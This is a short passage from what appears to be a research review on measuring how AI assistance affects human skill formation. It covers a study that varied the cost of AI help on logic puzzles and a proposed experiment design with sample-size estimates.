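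Researchers can also make some uses of AI easier than others, for example by randomly blocking copy and paste or charging for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied the cost of AI help with logic puzzles. People who asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without AI, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. That difference could come from selection. Comparing everyone offered cheap help with everyone offered expensive help would avoid this problem.

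In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) proposes experiments that vary whether AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation, and that link records of use to tests of what people can do alone. A trial would need about 400 students per group, or 1,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between any two groups. That is more students than the Turkish trial had, but far fewer than already use ALEKS.
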